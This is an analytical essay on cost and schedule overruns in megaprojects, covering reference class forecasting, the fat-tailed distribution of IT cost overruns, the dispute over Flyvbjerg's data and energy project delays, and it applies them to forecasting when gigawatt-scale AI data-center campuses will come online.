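# Megaproject cost and schedule overruns as a reference class for AI infrastructure

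## What counts as an overrun, and how does a reference class forecast work?

A megaproject, such as a nuclear plant or a high-speed railway, costs about a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many organisations. Most megaprojects cost more and take longer than their planners expected, and a minority overrun by several times the estimate. In the 2020s technology companies began building a new kind, the AI campus, which has one or more data center buildings for AI chips, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. The biggest campuses need a gigawatt of electricity or more, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI campuses using satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

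Delays at these campuses matter to people other than their owners, because many forecasts of AI progress depend on how fast computing power grows, and some of them assume that announced capacity will arrive on the announced date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, for example, puts the doubling time of the largest site's computing capacity at seven months, and its data set contains 10 past observations and 5 projections. If big campuses are delayed the way big railways are, the projected capacity will arrive later than planned. Testing whether they are requires a fixed definition of "late".

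### Measuring an overrun

The arithmetic is easy. The UK Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 study of several thousand finished projects, uses the usual formulas:

- cost overrun = actual cost ÷ estimated cost − 1
- schedule overrun = actual duration ÷ estimated duration − 1

A project estimated at $10 billion that ends up costing $14 billion has a ratio of final to estimated cost of 1.4, or an overrun of 40%. Both costs have to be in constant prices. Otherwise, general inflation would make any decade-long project show an overrun, even if its planners got every quantity right.

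The estimate in the formula also leaves out contingency, the reserve that planners hold for surprises, so a 20% overrun doesn't mean that the owner ran out of money. A Department for Transport note on British rail projects warns against that reading, because costs rose by only 7% on average across the stages of a project when contingencies and standard uplifts were included.

The harder choice is the baseline, the point from which to measure the overrun. Suppose a company announces in January 2025 that it will open a $10 billion campus in January 2028. Its board commits the money a year later, when the estimate is $12 billion and the opening date is July 2028. Crews break ground in July 2026 with a budget of $13 billion and a promised opening in January 2029. The campus reaches full capacity in July 2029 and costs $15 billion in constant prices.

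| Baseline | Planned duration | Actual duration | Schedule overrun | Estimated cost | Cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First announcement (January 2025) | 36 months | 54 months | 50% | $10 billion | 50% |
| Final investment decision (January 2026) | 30 months | 42 months | 40% | $12 billion | 25% |
| Construction start (July 2026) | 30 months | 36 months | 20% | $13 billion | 15% |

Every row describes the same campus. A journalist who remembers the announcement and the builder can both be right when the journalist calls it 18 months late and the builder calls it six months late.

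The usual baseline for an overrun is the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money to build, and "overrun" without qualification means overrun from that point. Researchers disagree sharply over this choice. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades compiling databases of overruns, counts from the decision to build because he wants to know whether the people who approved a project had good information. His critics Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who called his findings "fake news", prefer the budget at the signing of contracts, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) concede in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, which seems correct. Each baseline is fine for its own purpose, but comparing a number from one with a number from the other is misleading.

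In the Department for Transport study, the median cost overrun for rail is 19% whether one counts from the first outline case or from the final business case. The 80th percentile, the level that four projects in five stay under, drops from 121% to 60% between those two points. According to the study, early estimates anchor later ones, so the typical project carries the same error all the way through planning, while the few projects whose scope changes greatly account for the bad outcomes. This finding is probably less solid than it looks. The 80th percentile drops by the same 61 percentage points for railways, roads, bridges and buildings, which suggests that the analysts estimated the effect once and applied it to every class.

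### The stages of a campus and of a fab

An AI campus goes through announcement, land purchase, a power agreement, permits, construction, energization and full capacity, though the early stages overlap and their order varies. An announcement is weak evidence that the later stages will follow. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that by April 2026 developers in Texas had asked to connect 445.8 gigawatts of large loads through 2033, while 5.9 gigawatts were drawing power. The grid operator had not yet received any studies for 321 gigawatts of the requests. Epoch AI includes a planned data center in its database only if construction has started and Epoch judges that the owner has a significant chance of finishing.

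Getting a power agreement is itself a long process. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes it for the main Texas grid, which ERCOT operates. A customer who wants 75 megawatts or more at one site applies to the local transmission company and submits a step-by-step schedule for reaching full demand. The transmission company studies whether the grid can serve that demand reliably, and ERCOT reviews the studies. The customer then signs agreements, posts financial security and gives notice to proceed with the connection. Once the site is ready, it needs a further approval to switch on. Many requests exceed a gigawatt, and adding one can change the results for nearby projects, whose studies may then have to start again. If the grid needs new equipment first, the parties revise the schedule to fit the date of the upgrades. A campus can therefore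 get part of its power on time and the rest late.

A campus can therefore be late in two ways. It can be late to energization, when a building or campus first draws the power needed to run its chips, or late to full capacity. Epoch AI records when construction starts (visible land clearing), when a site first becomes operational and when it passes one gigawatt. When it has no direct evidence of operation, it assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof goes on. Companies are less consistent, because some call a site operational when it draws power and others when the chips come online.

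A campus can overrun its construction budget as badly as a railway and still have only a mild overrun in total cost, because most of the money goes on computing equipment. Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt includes $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If the construction part ran 40% over, the total would rise by about 13%.

Once permits are in hand, a fab, or semiconductor chip factory, goes through three main stages. Builders first put up the shell, which accounts for 20 to 40% of the capital cost, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). They then install the tools. A big fab can hold 2,000 of them, with an average of 50 pipe and utility connections each. The last stage is volume production, when the plant makes chips in commercial quantities. The reported build time depends on which stages are counted. *No Permits,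 No Fabs* gives an average of 918 days, about 30 months, from construction start to production for American fabs of the 2010s. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports 38 months from permitting and design to the first wafers. Both numbers are durations rather than overruns, since a fab that was planned to take 38 months and took 38 months finished on time.

### Reference class forecasting

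*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had needed less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was hardly used.

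Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called this error the planning fallacy. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traces it to the "internal approach", in which the forecaster thinks through the parts of the job at hand and ignores how similar jobs turned out. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and bad weather doesn't stop work. Each mishap is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. People don't intuitively grasp how these small risks add up. Adding a safety margin rarely fixes the error, because the padded figure stays too close to the original. Being skeptical of plans in general rarely fixes it either, since Buehler (1994) describes people who think such predictions are usually unrealistic and still believe their own next one.

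Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call this the outside view, and reference class forecasting is the procedure for taking it. Suppose an owner makes the final investment decision in January 2027 and plans to open the project four years later, in January 2031.

The forecaster begins by choosing a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough for their results to serve as a forecast. The class has to be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its projects are comparable to the new one. The Department for Transport study treats 20 to 30 similar projects as enough and fewer than 20 as too few. Kahneman and Tversky's way of widening the class was to compare percentage overruns instead of absolute costs. Percentage overruns measure how realistic the planners were, so development projects can be compared even if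 they share no technology.

Next comes the collection of each project's overrun, from the same baseline. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls getting valid data the hardest and slowest part of the whole exercise. The forecaster sorts the overruns from smallest to largest and reads off the percentile that matches the risk the owner will accept. Take the department's class of 133 railways. Its median schedule overrun is 20% and its 80th percentile is 61%:

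- median: 4 years × 1.20 = 4.8 years, or autumn 2031
- 80th percentile: 4 years × 1.61 = 6.4 years, or mid-2033

The owner has an even chance of opening by autumn 2031. To be 80% sure of keeping a promise, the owner should promise mid-2033.

Flyvbjerg recommends the median for investors with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, and the 80th percentile or higher for someone with a single project and no spare money. A portfolio's total depends on the mean, though, which is higher than the median when a few projects have very large overruns. The mean overrun for the railways is 28%, even after the analysts trimmed the most extreme 5% at each end.

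If an owner has good reason to expect a smaller overrun than the class average, Kahneman and Tversky allow the forecast to reflect it, but only as far as such reasons have predicted results before. The corrected forecast is the class average plus r × (the owner's estimate − the class average), where r is the correlation between past estimates and past outcomes. When r is 0, the forecast is the class average. If the owner's evidence points to a 10% overrun, the class average is 28% and r is 0.3, the forecast is 28 − 0.3 × 18, or about 23%.

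The choice of class also affects the forecast. The department's class of 112 buildings has a median schedule overrun of only 5% but an 80th percentile of 68%. For the same four-year plan, those figures give forecasts of 4.2 and 6.7 years. Which class suits an AI campus is contested, because far fewer than 20 gigawatt-scale campuses exist. Figures for a single class can also change over time. In 2004 the median uplift for rail costs was 40%, based on 46 projects. By 2020, with 355 projects, it had fallen to 19%, although the 80th percentile barely changed, from 57% to 60%.

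Those 2004 figures were the method's first practical use. The British Treasury had concluded that the people who appraised public projects were systematically too optimistic, and the Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to measure by how much. The figures were first applied that October, to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters put the cost at about £320 million, including £64 million for contingency and optimism. The reviewers, Ove Arup, removed that allowance, applied the rail uplifts to the £255 million base cost and got £357 million at the median and £400 million at the 80th percentile. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* still requires an outside view of this kind. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the other users.

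The evidence that reference class forecasting works is encouraging but thin, and it comes from a review by Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database. That review, the department's study, cites better forecasts for a hydropower dam and 420 Turkish buildings, and better odds of finishing on time and on budget for small samples of offshore wind farms. Even a sound risk reserve can't fix a badly run project. The department used the method for HS2, Britain's troubled high-speed railway, and *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, an article from the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), argues that the failure was not in the maths. ICE's earlier review of the line blamed unclear goals, shifting priorities and too little preparation before the commitment to build.

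Databases of finished projects leave out abandoned ones, like those of the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up. A reference class also doesn't include any outcome worse than the worst in its history. This is a serious gap if overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases are far more common than under a normal distribution.

### Why projects overrun

People who study overruns offer four main explanations. Optimism, or the planning fallacy, is honest error. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately understating cost or time to win approval. Scope change means the owner changes what the builders must build. Bad luck covers floods, strikes and price shocks.

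Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the first two are the root causes. In their transport data, 86% of projects cost more than estimated, whereas bad luck alone, they say, would produce about as many underruns as overruns. They also cite confessions of outright deception. One American planner told the researcher Martin Wachs of repeatedly lowering a project's cost estimates and raising its passenger forecasts to please a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts.

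The confessions are better evidence of dishonesty than the statistics, because projects can overrun even when planners are competent and honest. A four-year project can hardly finish three years early but can easily finish three years late, so a planner who honestly gives the most likely date will be late more often than early. Similarly, an owner who collects ten honest estimates and picks the site with the earliest date has probably picked an underestimate.

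Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attribute overruns mainly to scope change and complexity. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that scope changes are so regular that a planner who leaves them out has underestimated the job. This is good advice for forecasters, but calling underestimation the cause of the resulting overruns stretches the word. A company that expands a campus from one gigawatt to two halfway through the project will exceed its first budget even if nobody misjudged anything.

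These explanations call for different remedies. An honest optimist will welcome a reference class forecast, but someone who deliberately understated the numbers has no use for one, so Flyvbjerg wants independent reviewers and penalties for misleading forecasts. An outsider reading a company's announcement can worry less about motives, because the overruns in a reference class already reflect all four causes. The correction holds as long as the new project has a similar mix of causes, but the mix may well differ for AI campuses. A company spending its own cash has less reason to underestimate costs than a city seeking a grant, but its customers and investors like to hear an early completion date.

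## How often do large projects overrun, and how extreme are the worst cases?

Most published figures on overruns come from Flyvbjerg's database, which contains more than 16,000 projects of 25 types, according to Välilä (2024) in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business article about Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner's 2023 book, reports that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. That figure is of little use to a forecaster because it counts a bridge that opens a week late the same as a nuclear plant that triples in cost. The size of the overrun is more useful, and it varies enormously between types of project.

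### Twenty-three types of project

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost overruns of information technology (IT) projects with those of 22 other project types. The sample has 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT, according to a summary by Percival, who writes a newsletter on government reform. The paper measures overruns from the final investment decision.

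The table below shows how far apart the averages are. The transport rows come from Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects*, which summarises an earlier set of Flyvbjerg's data, and the IT row comes from a 2022 Flyvbjerg study. The other rows come from Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns*. Lin's 120% for nuclear power matches the 2023 book's figure, as given in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

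| Project type | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Roads | 24% |
| Bridges | 32% |
| Tunnels | 36% |
| Rail | 40% |
| IT | 80% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear storage | 238% |

Some of these averages rest on very few cases. The road figure comes from 869 projects and the tunnel figure from 48. *Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) found that every Olympics since 1960 had gone over budget, by 172% on average. *What 64 Years of Olympic Cost Overruns Can Teach US* (Percival) describes a newer count of 23 Games up to 2024, which gives an average of 159% and finds no lasting improvement in 64 years. In a class of about two dozen, adding or revising a few cases can move the average by more than ten percentage points.

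IT is in the middle of the table and looks safer by some measures, but a minority of projects account for essentially all of its average overrun. Percival reports that only 41% of the IT projects in the 2025 sample went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear power projects and all of the Olympics. About 18% of the IT projects went over by more than half, and these overran by an average of 453%, or about five and a half times the estimated cost in total. They would give IT a mean overrun of 82% even if all the others had come in exactly on budget.

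Flyvbjerg's team summarised the extremes with a tail exponent, a. The chance of exceeding a cost ratio x falls as x^−a, so a smaller exponent means extreme overruns are more likely. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* found an exponent of 0.92 for IT projects and no other project type with an exponent of 1 or below. A distribution with an exponent in that range has no finite mean.

### The IT sample

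Extreme overruns are rare by definition, so claims about them need a lot of data. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. Of the 367 firms asked for records, 29 agreed. Some were software suppliers or consultancies with many clients, so the 29 provided records of 2,739 projects from 872 firms. The other 2,653 projects came from 104 US government agencies, through freedom of information requests.

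The researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 of the projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The worst ratio, 280, came from a small job customising workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. The standard deviation was 8.5, so that job was about 33 standard deviations above the mean, which would be practically impossible if the ratios followed a normal distribution.

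Among the IT projects, underruns were about as common as overruns. Flyvbjerg treats a shortage of underruns as evidence of bias, so by his test the typical IT planner is not biased. The estimates were roughly right except in the extreme cases.

The projects cost $56.5 billion in total, at 2015 prices. A single private project accounted for $8.7 billion of that, or about 15%.

The projects in this sample are mostly software systems, and they provide no direct evidence about data centers. The most common kinds manage supply chains, company-wide planning and staff. The mean budget was $6.6 million and the median $0.7 million. The largest was $594 million, so none was a megaproject when its owner approved it. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $38 billion, roughly 60 times the largest budget. The researchers split the sample into thirds by budget and found similar tails in each. This is some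 evidence that size doesn't matter within the sample, but it gives little basis for extending the result to a construction project as large as an AI campus.

### Fitting the tail

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the large overruns follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of the ratio makes a project rarer by the same factor, however far out one goes. They followed a standard recipe by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman:

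1. They assumed that the power law covers every project over budget (ratio above 1.0) and found the exponent that makes the observed data most likely. It was 3.2.
2. They tried every other starting point and kept the one that minimised the largest gap between the fitted and observed curves. The best start was a ratio of 2.0, where the exponent was 2.3.
3. They redrew the sample at random 5,000 times and refitted it each time to see how much the answers moved. The exponent averaged 2.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The starting point was much less certain, at 2.05 with a standard deviation of 1.22.
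4. They tested whether the data differ detectably from the power law. Two tests gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so they do not.
5. They repeated the procedure with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal curve.

The natural alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution, which also has many small overruns and a few big ones, but whose extremes eventually thin out faster. Little had earlier found that the ratio of actual to planned duration was lognormal for 106 software projects at one company. For the cost data, the same two tests rejected the lognormal, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, and a direct comparison favoured the power law with a p-value below 0.001.

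The direct comparison is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. It covered all ratios above 1.0, although the best-fitting power law only begins at 2.0, so much of the comparison was over mild overruns, which are not in dispute. Passing a goodness-of-fit test also shows only that the data don't rule a distribution out. The evidence that the tail is far fatter than a normal curve's is overwhelming. An exact power law is a reasonable reading of the data, but other fat-tailed curves might fit nearly as well.

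A mixture of normal distributions, some narrow and some wide, can also look like a power law. Such a mixture could arise if, for example, small projects get less scrutiny and so have more scattered results. The researchers split the sample by budget, type of system, project length and data source, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups' tails.

### What the exponent implies

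The 2.3 in the 2022 study describes the density of the distribution, or how thickly projects cluster around a given ratio. To get the chance of exceeding a ratio, one adds up the density over everything above it, and this lowers the exponent by one. The tail exponent is therefore 1.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate:

- chance of exceeding a ratio x = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3
- chance of exceeding ten times the estimate = 5^−1.3, or about 12%
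- median ratio = 2 × 2^(1 ÷ 1.3), or about 3.4
- mean ratio = 2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7

A few very large overruns raise the mean to two and a half times the median. An owner whose project has just passed double its budget can expect the final cost to be more than three times the budget, with roughly a one in eight chance that it will be more than ten times.

The group contains 495 projects. The study gives its share as 26.5%, which must mean 26.5% of the projects that went over budget, because 495 is only about 11% of all 4,677. If those 11% averaged 8.7 times their expected cost, they contributed 0.92 to the overall mean of 1.8, and the remaining 89% must have averaged almost 1.0. This agrees with the arithmetic from the 2025 sample. Most IT projects cost what their planners expected, and a small group accounts for the average overrun.

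The fit is also roughly accurate for the worst case. It implies that one project in 495 should exceed a ratio of about 240, and the actual maximum was 280. Doubling the sample would make the expected worst case about 1.7 times as bad, because the expected maximum grows as the number of projects to the power 0.77. A company that has run 20 IT projects without a disaster has therefore learned very little about how bad the next one could be.

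### Why two studies give different exponents

Both studies call their exponent alpha, and they mean different things by it. In the 2025 study alpha is already the tail exponent, so the number to compare with 0.92 is 1.3 rather than 2.3. The gap between 1.3 and 0.92 is still large in its effects, as the chances of going far beyond the start of the tail show:

| Ratio, as a multiple of where the tail starts | Chance with exponent 1.3 | Chance with exponent 0.92 |
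|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 41% | 53% |
| 5 times | 12% | 23% |
| 10 times | 5% | 12% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 1.4% |

The mean overrun is finite only if the exponent is above 1, a threshold that falls between the two values. The reason is clearest when overruns are grouped into bands, each ten times as large as the one before. With an exponent of 1.3, projects become 20 times rarer from one band to the next while their overruns grow only tenfold, so each band adds half as much to the mean as the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. With an exponent of 0.92, projects become only 8.3 times rarer, so each band adds 1.2 times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

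If the mean is infinite, the average of any sample depends heavily on its few worst projects and tends to rise as the sample grows, so that average is a poor basis for a budget. Real projects still have finite costs, since owners eventually run out of money or give up. Any sample of them therefore has a finite mean, like the 453% that Percival reports.

Different starting points for the tail can explain the different exponents. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues varied the starting point in their 2022 data, a ratio of 1.0 gave a tail exponent of 2.2, and a ratio of 2.0 gave 1.3. Starting points between 7.1 and 18.8 gave exponents below 1, because projects that cost more than ten times their estimate are more common than the main fit predicts. The 2022 data can therefore also produce a value like 0.92 if the tail starts at a high enough ratio. The samples also differ, with 4,677 cost ratios in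 one and 5,360 IT projects in the other. Chance may also play a part, since 0.92 is about two standard deviations below 1.3, with the uncertainty estimated by resampling.

The 2022 study concludes from that outer range that the average cost overrun of IT projects does not exist. This seems too strong, because the main fit implies a finite mean and predicts only about 60 projects beyond ten times the estimate. Even if the true number is somewhat higher, so few projects are weak evidence that the mean is infinite.

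A reference class forecast mostly avoids the issue because it uses percentiles. Since 18% of IT projects overran by more than half, the 80th percentile overrun is a little under 50%, lower than the 60% that the Department for Transport found for railways. With the 2022 fit, the 95th percentile IT project costs about 3.6 times its estimate and the 99th about 12 times. An IT owner who wants to be 80% sure of staying within budget therefore needs a proportionally smaller reserve than a railway owner, but being 99% sure would require a reserve that a board is unlikely to approve.

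### Schedule overruns in IT

For forecasts of when something will open, delay matters more than cost, and the evidence on delay is thinner. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 projects. These also fitted a power law, starting at an 8% delay, with a density exponent of 3.3 and so a tail exponent of 2.3. Among projects more than 8% late:

- mean duration = 1.08 × 2.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.9 times the plan
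- chance of taking more than twice as long as planned = (2 ÷ 1.08)^−2.3, or about 24%
- chance of taking more than ten times as long = (10 ÷ 1.08)^−2.3, or about 0.6%

Long delays are common in this group, but extremely long ones are rare. The tail exponent for schedule overruns is above 2, so their mean and variance are both finite, and their averages are much more reliable than those of cost overruns. The tail exponent for effort (working time) was 1.6, between those for cost and schedule, but only 158 projects had effort data.

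Other samples also suggest that schedules overrun less than budgets. Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found that the worst sixth of projects in an earlier sample overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) examined 1,355 public IT projects that were much larger than those in the 2022 sample, with an average cost of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun, but 18% overran their budgets by more than a quarter. The projects took 24% longer than expected on average, and each extra year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk.

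One possible reason for the gap is that owners hire more people when a project falls behind, which raises the cost but reduces the delay. Another is that projects years behind schedule get cancelled and drop out of the sample, while those that are only over budget get finished. None of these studies separates the two explanations. Under the first, a rich owner can expect small delays, but under the second, the schedule figures are too optimistic because they leave out the worst delays.

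### How one fault could produce an extreme overrun

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reviews four explanations for why IT is so risky: the field is young and has weak standards; progress on invisible software is hard to judge; project goals are often vague; and staff resist changes to how they work. The data neither prove nor rule out any of them. The paper adds its own explanations, including bespoke design.

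All of these could make projects go wrong more often, but they don't clearly explain why a few projects have gigantic overruns while many finish on budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose a mechanism in the 2022 study. An IT system consists of many components, such as databases, applications and the links between them. If a component that nothing else relies on is faulty, the team only has to fix that component. If 75 other components rely on it, the team may have to rework all of them, and then everything that relies on those.

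The idea comes from models of forest fires. Lightning strikes a random tree and the fire spreads to any trees next to it, so a strike that would burn only one isolated tree would burn the whole of a dense stand. The size of the fire depends far more on how the trees happen to be connected than on the strength of the lightning.

To test the mechanism, the researchers simulated a project with 300 components, close to the 273 applications another researcher had counted in the investment arm of a European bank. Each component costs one unit, so a project with no extra costs totals 300. About half the components have no dependents, 150 have between one and five, one has 25 and one has 75. In each run, the program picks a component at random and gives it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units. It adds the same extra cost to every dependent, then to their dependents, and so on until no dependents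 remain. The researchers ran the simulation 5,000 times.

Connections between components can greatly enlarge an overrun. If an extra cost of 140 units, the middle of the range, hits a component with no dependents, the project costs 440 instead of 300, an overrun of 47%. If it hits the component with 75 dependents, at least 76 components each cost an extra 140, and the project costs more than 36 times its budget. The extra costs of single components were spread evenly over their range, with no fat tail, yet the project totals fitted a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 of the real projects.

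The simulation shows that such cascades can produce a fat tail, but it is weak evidence that they produced the one in the real data. The simulated tail starts at 29 times the budget, whereas the real one starts at twice. On average, about 880 of the 5,000 runs (18%) fell in the simulated tail, but the curve for real projects puts only about 0.3% of them beyond 29 times the budget. The exponent was very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the fit barely passed its test, with a p-value of 0.07. The researchers also built in two heavily connected components and a maximum fault of 280 units, which they took from the worst project in the data.

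They acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism on actual projects. In the simulation, nobody steps in to contain a fault, and the overruns are far worse than real ones. They treat the two as comparable and suggest that managers' efforts to contain overruns may have little effect, but the difference is at least as consistent with managers stopping most faults early.

The idea remains plausible and could be tested. If it is correct, projects whose parts depend heavily on one another should have a fatter tail of overruns than modular projects with the same budget.

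### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

Almost all these numbers come from one group of researchers, and their critics think the data are bad. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attacked the 2002 paper that established Flyvbjerg's reputation, a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Forster (2018) quotes their case at length in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. They argue that the sample is too small and unrepresentative, because governments built many thousands of transport projects in the same period. They also consider comparisons between the projects meaningless, because the projects span most of the twentieth century and many legal systems, and they object to Flyvbjerg's early baseline.

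The objection about sample size is mistaken, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain in their 2018 reply. A poll of Iceland needs as many respondents as a poll of the United States, because precision depends on sample size and hardly at all on population size. They also argue that percentage overruns can be compared across countries even where costs can't. Later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results to the first.

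The more serious complaint is that the sampled projects are not typical. Flyvbjerg's group includes every project with data it judges valid, and it warned in its 2002 paper that such a sample is probably unrepresentative. But the group argues that the true record is worse than the sample. Organisations that keep good records probably manage their projects well, and keeping records may itself improve results. Managers of disastrous projects have reason to withhold their figures, and those who do share them can choose the estimate that makes their results look best.

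This is plausible, but the opposite bias is also possible. Auditors, journalists and researchers all take an interest in disasters, so a notorious project may leave more usable data than a dull one. The replies cite statistical significance, but that doesn't rule out either bias, because a large sample with a skewed selection gives a precise but wrong estimate.

The IT data allow a partial check on whether firms withhold their worst projects. Private firms volunteered about half of the sample, and only 8% of those asked agreed to take part. The law required US agencies to report their projects and to release the figures on request. If the volunteers had held back their disasters, their tail should be thinner than the agencies', but Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.648). Private projects had a lower mean ratio than public ones, 1.4 against 2.1,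 but with tails this fat a few projects could account for the gap. Both halves of the sample also leave out cancelled projects, so the check doesn't cover them.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui countered Flyvbjerg's finding that 86% of projects go over budget with an analysis by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which put the share at 34% for 836 Australian transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues convincingly rebutted that analysis. Early cost data were missing for 68% of the projects, and the institute assumed that none of those had overrun early on. Where it found no public evidence of an overrun, it counted the project as on budget. It also deleted 56 of the 542 projects in its main source because their overruns exceeded the largest in a smaller set that its staff had compiled by hand. Removing the top tenth of overruns severely distorts a fat-tailed distribution. In the smaller set, 65%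 of projects went over budget, and the average overrun across the whole set was 52%, compared with 28% in Flyvbjerg's own transport data.

The argument continued in 2019 but was less productive. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, repeated that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on artifacts of method. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, answered that their critics had ignored 13 of the 14 statistical errors in the original attack. The critics had fixed the other one without saying so. Their manuscript had advised planners to report uncertainty as a standard deviation, and they removed that advice from the printed version after Flyvbjerg objected. He was right to object, because a standard deviation treats overruns and underruns as equally likely and has no stable value when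 the tail is fat enough.

The critics' strongest objection is about access to the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted the data public so that others could reproduce the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree in principle but say their sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Välilä considers the database's value for studying forecast errors beyond question, but says it isn't freely accessible. He adds that the papers based on it don't give their exact methods for adjusting for inflation or converting currencies, and that most don't specify which costs they count. Outsiders therefore can't refit the IT tail from a different starting point or check whether the $1,500 workflow project belongs in the sample.

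*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) uses public records to analyse the cost estimates for every project in Sweden's national investment plans from 2004 to 2022, so nobody could choose which projects to include. It covers one country and one sector, where extreme cases will be few. Researchers could test Flyvbjerg's percentages for transport by pooling similar records from several countries. For IT, they could start with the US agencies' filings, which other researchers can also request.

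## Which power plants and transmission lines are built late?

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University compiled a separate database of planned and actual figures for 662 energy projects in 83 countries, dating from 1936 to 2024. Their 2025 study, *Beyond economies of scale*, covers power plants larger than one megawatt, transmission lines longer than 10 kilometres, and some plants that make hydrogen or capture carbon. More than 60% of the projects went over budget. According to Hurley's summary for their institute, the average project cost 40% more than planned and took almost two years longer. An AI campus needs a power plant, and usually a transmission line, to run its chips, so a delay to either can delay its opening.

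The 662 projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports. Total spending therefore overran by about 67%, although the average project overran by only 40.6%. Both figures are correct. The average counts a small solar farm the same as a nuclear plant, while the total gives each project a weight equal to its budget. Suppose a $9 billion reactor doubles in cost and a $1 billion wind farm costs exactly what its owner expected. The average overrun is 50%, but the two together cost $19 billion instead of $10 billion, an overrun of 90%. In general:

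- total overrun = average overrun + (covariance of budget and overrun ÷ average budget)

The covariance is positive when projects with bigger budgets also overrun by larger percentages. Here the last term is about 27 percentage points, so the expensive projects must have had much larger percentage overruns than the cheap ones. Size may not be the cause, because the most expensive projects tend to be nuclear plants and dams, which might overrun at any size.

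### Cost and delay by technology

The differences between technologies are enormous. The figures for wind come from pv magazine and the others from Power Magazine:

| Technology | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | 102.5% |
| Hydropower | 36.7% |
| Geothermal | 20.7% |
| Coal, oil and gas | 9.7% |
| Wind | 5.2% |
| Solar | −2.2% |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% |

Flyvbjerg's data also show far larger overruns for nuclear power than for wind and solar, with gaps of roughly the same size. The two teams may have studied some of the same projects, but their agreement makes the ranking about as well supported as any finding in this field.

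Delays follow a similar order. On average, nuclear plants opened 35 months late, dams 27 months late and geothermal plants 11 months late, while solar farms and transmission lines were at most about a month late. Nuclear plants overran their schedules by 64% on average, which, combined with the 35-month delay, implies a typical planned schedule of about four and a half years.

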